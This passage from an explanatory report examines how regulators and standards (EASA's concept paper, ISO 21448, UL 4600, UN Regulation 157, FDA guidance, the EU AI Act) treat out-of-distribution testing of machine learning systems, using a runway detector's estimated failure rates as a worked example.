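A developer can also meet a target by using the system in fewer conditions. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) estimated that another runway detector, built by the autonomous-flight company Xwing, would fail in 58 of 10,000 approaches. The requirement was at most one. They stopped the estimate early to illustrate a failed requirement, so it is not a final assessment of the detector. They suggest that switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway could bring it within the limit. The aircraft would then need a reliable measure of its distance from the runway and other guidance further out, such as satellite positioning or a radio landing system.

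The same team also reduced exposure by training on every runway where the aircraft was expected to land, including those at 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served. This makes those runways familiar, but new weather or a new camera would still be OOD. The team's 3,488 real test images could not have confirmed the target because they came from nine flights. Nine flights without a failure would show only that fewer than about 28% of flights fail.

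### Testing where failures are likely

Durand and colleagues based their estimate on simulated approaches, chosen by a method from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). After each round of tests, a statistical model predicts where in the range of conditions the detector will fail. The next tests explore untried conditions or refine the boundary between success and failure. The method then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, which draws cases from a test distribution q that favours failures and corrects for the distortion:

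Estimated failure rate = (1/n)·Σ p(x)/q(x), over the test cases x that fail

Suppose that a detector always fails in conditions that make up one approach in 10,000 in service, and only in those conditions. Random testing would need about a million approaches to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the tester already knows which conditions cause the failures, 100 approaches are enough, with half drawn from those conditions and the results reweighted to match how common they are in service.

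The saving depends on finding the failures. A search that starts with a few dozen cases can miss a small region where the detector fails, and the predicted boundary may then put that region on the safe side. A simulator may also differ from reality, so *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests repeating a selection of the safe cases in real flights and comparing the results.

Importance sampling also can't supply the frequencies p(x). Durand and colleagues assumed that short distances were the most common, with only about 18% of cases more than 2 nautical miles from the runway. But an aircraft approaching at a steady speed spends equal time on each mile, so a camera that starts at their maximum distance of 4 miles would take half of its images beyond 2 miles. Failures there could therefore count for much more than they did in the estimate. Their example also varied only the distance and the angle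 of approach, so a detector that failed in low sun or with a noisy camera would have received the same score.

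## What do regulators and standards ask for?

European approval rules set no limit on how often the runway detector may fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Regulators ask developers to write down the conditions of use, show that their data cover these conditions, and test the model within and around them. Some also name OOD tests but let the developer choose the test cases and the pass mark.

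### How EASA treats learned models

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets out what the agency expects of applicants until formal rules exist. It is not binding, but EASA can turn the paper's objectives into conditions for a particular project. Most objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a provisional description of the evidence that would satisfy EASA.

The objectives replace parts of conventional software assurance that don't work for learned models. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and check that their tests exercise all of the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that engineers can't trace a network's parameters to requirements. Every input also activates all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage but provide almost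 no assurance.

EASA limits the risk by restricting what it will approve. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, the agency will at first accept learned components only below the two strictest aviation safety levels, A and B. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the model is a small part of a larger system. EASA also excludes models that keep learning in service.

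### Do the data cover the operational design domain?

Under Objective DM-07, the applicant should verify the data against a list of quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they cover every part of the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if they are drawn independently and with the right frequencies.

One way to check completeness is to divide each ODD parameter into intervals and count the data points in every combination of intervals. Suppose a runway detector's ODD has six parameters. Dividing each into ten intervals gives a million combinations, and the 2,212 test images from the earlier experiment could fill at most 0.2% of them. Dividing each into three intervals gives 729 combinations, with an average of about three images per combination. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the applicant can justify the size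 of the intervals.

Covering a combination is also much easier than testing it. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate in one combination is below 10% takes about 30 independent images without a failure. Doing this for all 729 combinations would take about 22,000 images.

Under DM-08, the applicant also confirms towards the end of development that the ODD was appropriate and that the test set covers all of it. EASA expects performance tests to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This takes far fewer cases than covering every combination, but it can miss faults that appear only when three conditions occur together.

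The result also depends on which parameters the applicant lists. EASA suggests including sensor properties, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or blur from vibration. If the runway detector's ODD had specified a permitted level of image noise, the coverage check would have included noisy images.

To check representativeness, the applicant can compare the distribution of altitude, time of day or image brightness in the data with the distribution expected in service. EASA advises choosing the statistical tests in advance, so that applicants can't pick whichever test their data pass. It also acknowledges that a few such quantities may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background. An alternative is to train a discriminator that gives familiar data sets a high probability and unfamiliar ones a low probability. Lee and Kang's results suggest a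 weakness in this approach, since detectors fitted to one set of unfamiliar data did much worse on another.

For safety-related systems, the test set should share no data points with the training data. Read literally, this rules out only exact copies, so it is weaker than splitting the data by runway, as Dario and colleagues did. EASA would also prefer real-world test data, supplemented by synthetic data, so a test on synthetic images alone would not meet that preference.

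EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) shows how difficult these checks are. It is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that Airbus Protect and two partners carried out for EASA. The team tried methods on networks that transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, find damage on aircraft, and help drones avoid collisions. They identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method could isolate even a few of them. All the methods gave imprecise information that needed expert analysis, and those tried on speech data gave no useful results.

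The team concluded that no single method is enough. It recommended using the operational design domain to plan data collection, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases in the data. An applicant's claim that its data are complete therefore still depends largely on expert judgement.

An applicant can also derive the ODD from recorded data, by measuring how close each combination of conditions is to those on record. The data then cover the ODD almost by construction. But any condition that nobody recorded falls outside the ODD, even one that aircraft will often meet, and the operator has to avoid it or detect it in flight.

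### Generalisation bounds do not cover shift

Under Objective LM-04, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap G between a model's error on the development data and its expected error on new data. It holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the development data were misleading.

EASA's example is based on the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible combination of answers. If a family has VC dimension d and the developer trains on N examples, then:

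G < √( (d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Suppose d and N are both one million and δ is 5%. The first part of the formula is then ln 2, or about 0.693, and the second adds only 0.000003, so the bound is about √0.693, or 0.83. A model that made no errors in training could therefore be wrong on up to 83% of new inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

More data would lower the bound, but very slowly. With the same VC dimension, reducing it to ten percentage points would take about 730 million examples, and to one point about 124 billion. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The MLEAP team tried several kinds of bound and got precise results for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive ones for deep networks. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate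 negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them can perform worse on new data.

EASA therefore also allows bounds that rely on a large test set and don't depend on the complexity of the model. For a finished model and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

True error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The runway detector's measured failure rate was 20.2%. If its 2,212 test images were independent, the margin at 95% confidence would be 2.6 points, which puts the upper limit at 22.8%. If only the 79 runways count as independent, the margin on the average failure rate per runway is 13.8 points.

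Neither formula covers distribution shift, because both assume that new data come from the same distribution as the sample. EASA describes the error on new data as the error expected in operation, which is correct only if the data in operation resemble the sample. The runway detector failed on 81.6% of images with severe noise, which is consistent with the limit of 22.8% because that limit never applied to noisy images.

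Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should check the bounds on the test set. If the test set came from the same source as the training data, this check can't reveal the problem either. An applicant could meet both objectives and still have no evidence of how the system performs with a new camera.

### Stability, robustness and OOD test cases

Evidence about unfamiliar conditions has to come from other objectives. In the table below, an edge case has a rare value for one ODD parameter, and a corner case has rare values for several at once.

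| Objective | What the applicant verifies | Test cases that EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | The trained model stays stable when inputs fluctuate, for instance through sensor noise | Ordinary, edge and corner cases across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Edge and corner cases within the ODD, OOD cases and adversarial cases |
| IMP-10 | The version that runs on the aircraft's computer is robust in adverse conditions | Edge and corner cases within the ODD, and OOD cases |

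Testing against these objectives would probably have exposed the runway detector's main weaknesses. EASA gives sensor noise as an example of a disturbance to test under LM-12. Fog is outside this detector's ODD, so foggy images would be natural OOD cases for LM-13 and IMP-10.

However, EASA mentions OOD cases only in the means of compliance, and the objectives refer just to "adverse conditions". EASA does not specify how many OOD cases the applicant needs, how they should differ from the training data, or how often the model may fail on them. The applicant sets the acceptable levels of stability and robustness. One company could claim compliance after testing on a few dozen artificially fogged pictures, and another after test flights in 20 countries.

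It is also unclear what counts as passing an OOD test. If fog hides the runway, reporting no runway may be the safest response, but counting only correct bounding boxes as successes would penalise it. The applicant should therefore define the correct response to each kind of OOD case before the test.

The MLEAP team found that current methods can mostly verify robustness only locally. For example, a formal method might prove that a network's answer stays the same for every image that differs from a given image by less than a set amount per pixel. This is stronger evidence than testing a few altered copies, but it does not apply to other images, such as those of a different airport. Statistical tests can sample a wider range of images but do not cover all of them, so the team recommends combining methods.

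The terms also vary between documents. EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, whereas the MLEAP team notes that international standards tend to use "robustness" for both. A draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as an AI system's ability to give the same output under specified changes to the input. A certifier who reads that a model is "stable" still needs to know which changes the developer specified.

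Another objective, LM-11, covers random variation between copies of a model. Under it, EASA asks for an analysis of how the training process responds to changes in the training data, random starting values and similar choices. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied. EASA does not explicitly ask the applicant to repeat the OOD tests on each copy, although D'Amour and colleagues found the largest differences between copies in OOD tests.

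For certification, EASA treats a new airport as a possible distribution shift. In its example, a function approved for one airport may need new approval for a second. The applicant would collect data for the changed operational design domain and address the objectives on data, bounds, stability and robustness again, even if the model had not changed.

### Where the aviation rules stand

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for AI rules. The proposal contains detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

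EASA (2026) has also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, so the system may have nobody to hand over to when it receives an unfamiliar input.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two changes that could affect OOD evaluation. One is "shadow operations", in which a system processes real data from service to gather evidence. This could reveal shifts that the developer's test set missed. The other is credit for a net safety benefit. A developer who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The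 case for this credit would be weak if the developer had measured the benefit only in familiar conditions.

EASA expects research projects and industry standards to help it complete its means of compliance. The most relevant standard for learned models is a joint draft by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The FAA agrees on suitable evidence with each applicant and plans to develop broader standards from that experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose a function at level D, the least critical of the four levels discussed earlier, because the pilot remains in charge. Its first submission described the network's ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then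 agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

The American approach produces evidence about real products sooner, while the European one gives applicants a clearer idea of what to expect. To sell in both markets, a manufacturer has to satisfy both authorities, so Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend harmonising the two approaches or at least making them work side by side.

### Road vehicles

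ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual lorry. It classifies driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a target they have set and justified.

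This search is close to OOD evaluation, because a scenario that nobody thought of may well be missing from the training data. But unforeseen scenarios and OOD scenarios are not the same. Engineers may know that people sometimes push bicycles across motorways, yet have no pictures of it. And a large set of recordings sometimes contains hazards that nobody has noticed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS (2025) used an AI-based motor controller to show how developers might apply such standards. The design combines measures during development with measures in operation, such as a check for out-of-distribution data.

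UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It lists many hazards and conditions that the developer should consider, but it does not set a pass mark for the product's performance. The developer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient, then track safety indicators while the product is in use to check whether the argument still holds.

United Nations rules do set some numerical limits, but for the behaviour of the vehicle, not the accuracy of a model. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The original version, from 2021, requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than:

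v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. If the car is 10 metres a second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. This is a clear requirement that an authority can test on a track. But passing the test with an ordinary hatchback does not show that the car's camera would recognise a trailer carrying a boat. The regulation therefore also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events after approval.

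Some evaluators also consider conditions outside a system's operational design domain (ODD). The University of Warwick describes OASISS, a framework for checking the data used to train and test self-driving systems. In its example, a car is not designed for snow but will drive in London, where it occasionally snows. OASISS checks whether the data still include snowy scenarios and whether the car can handle additional situations safely. This is useful because the car may encounter snow during a journey even if its ODD excludes it.

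### Medical devices

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, the data should represent the intended patients, and the test data should be independent of the training data. Developers should consider every source of dependence, including the patients, the data acquisition method and the site. A random split of scans from one hospital would therefore be hard to defend, as the pneumonia and sepsis models discussed earlier show.

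In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers them from design to monitoring in use. It recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. It does not set a general accuracy threshold, since the acceptable number of missed cases depends on the disease and on what doctors do with the result.

Individual devices can still have numerical targets. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Before a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, its developer set targets of 85% sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, but this result applies only to the kinds of site, patient and camera in the trial.

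The FDA also lets developers include a plan for future changes in the original application. The plan describes which parts of the model may change and how the developer will test each new version. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. Retraining can change OOD performance even if the held-out score stays the same, so the plan should include the OOD tests.

### The EU AI Act

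Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The developer must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article does not mention OOD tests or set a minimum accuracy.

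Article 10 also requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. Article 9 requires tests against measures and probability thresholds that the developer defined beforehand, and Article 72 requires monitoring once the system is on the market. A developer who sold a diagnostic model across Europe after testing it in only one country would therefore struggle to show compliance, even though no article mentions distribution shift.

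European standards bodies are drafting standards that specify methods for meeting these general duties. Until those standards are complete, developers and authorities have a lot of room to disagree about what "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" require.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft and road vehicles through sector law rather than directly, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. For vehicles, much depends on whether an AI model counts as a "safety component", a concept that *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and Junklewitz, 2025) identifies as important.

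The timetable has changed too. According to the Council of the EU, most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that some amended rules began to apply on 2 December 2026. Guides based on the 2024 text may be out of date, so developers should take the date for their product from the amended law.

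### How the requirements compare

| Rule or guidance | OOD tests | Numerical pass mark | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Named, but without a list of cases | The applicant sets it | Monitoring and recorded data |
| ISO 21448 | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios | The developer sets a risk target | Monitoring in the field |
| UL 4600 | Left to the safety case | None for performance | Safety indicators |
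| UN Regulation No. 157 | Set driving scenarios, which may or may not be OOD for the model | Yes, for the vehicle's behaviour | Reports from manufacturers |
| FDA principles and draft guidance | Representative and independent test data, with attention to site | Depends on the device | Monitoring, with planned changes |
| EU AI Act | Representative data and general robustness | The developer defines it in advance | Monitoring required |

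EASA's guidance is the only document in the table that explicitly names OOD test cases, and it is not yet binding. The UN regulation has the most concrete pass marks, but a car can meet them without anyone knowing how unfamiliar the test scenes were to its model. The FDA and the AI Act mainly ask for data that match the intended use. Following this advice properly brings many conditions that would have been OOD into the test, but it protects less against conditions that nobody expected.

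The regulators and standards all rely to some extent on monitoring after approval, which can reveal a shift that the developer missed, but only once the system is in use.

### Why regulators prefer limits and process to a score

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gave reasons against relying on test results alone, which also weigh against setting a single minimum OOD accuracy. A learned model's behaviour depends on its data and training, and can change with the operating context. Authorities therefore need to know how the developer selected the data, what the system is for and where its limits are. They should also ask for more evidence where the safety risk is greater or people rely more heavily on the output.

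Another reason is that nobody can test every input. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts this and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". EASA uses the ODD instead of tracing each output to a written rule. An engineer may be unable to explain why the network placed a box where it did, but can show that the aircraft was in conditions the developer had declared and tested.

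Earlier results support this caution. The runway detector's failure rate varied widely with the kind of image damage, and no practical test could confirm the failure rates required at the strictest safety levels. A universal score would also need the same test set for every system, which developers would soon learn to pass.

The main objection is that a developer can follow a good process and still produce a model that fails. If the ODD leaves out image noise, the data can cover every listed parameter and still contain no noisy images. Objectives such as LM-12 reduce this risk, but they depend on engineers anticipating the right disturbances. Written limits also protect people only if the operator can tell when conditions are outside them.

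Letting applicants set their own thresholds makes approvals harder to compare. An airline choosing between two approved detectors might find that one developer tested with mild noise and the other with severe noise, and that they accepted different failure rates. An authority with little experience of machine learning may also struggle to tell whether a threshold is demanding or easy to meet.

Supporters of the process approach can reply that it can include measurement. EASA's objectives require the applicant to evaluate performance on a test set and use the result in the safety assessment, where the harm from a failure determines what is acceptable. A threshold derived this way is better justified than a round number applied to every system.

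Regulators could also make approvals more comparable without adopting a universal score. For one situation, a vehicle cutting in, the UN regulation specifies exactly when the car must avoid a collision. An aviation authority could likewise list the disturbances that every landing camera must be tested against, with severities in physical units, and still leave the acceptable failure rate to the safety assessment. Developers would train for the listed disturbances, so the authority would also need some unannounced tests.
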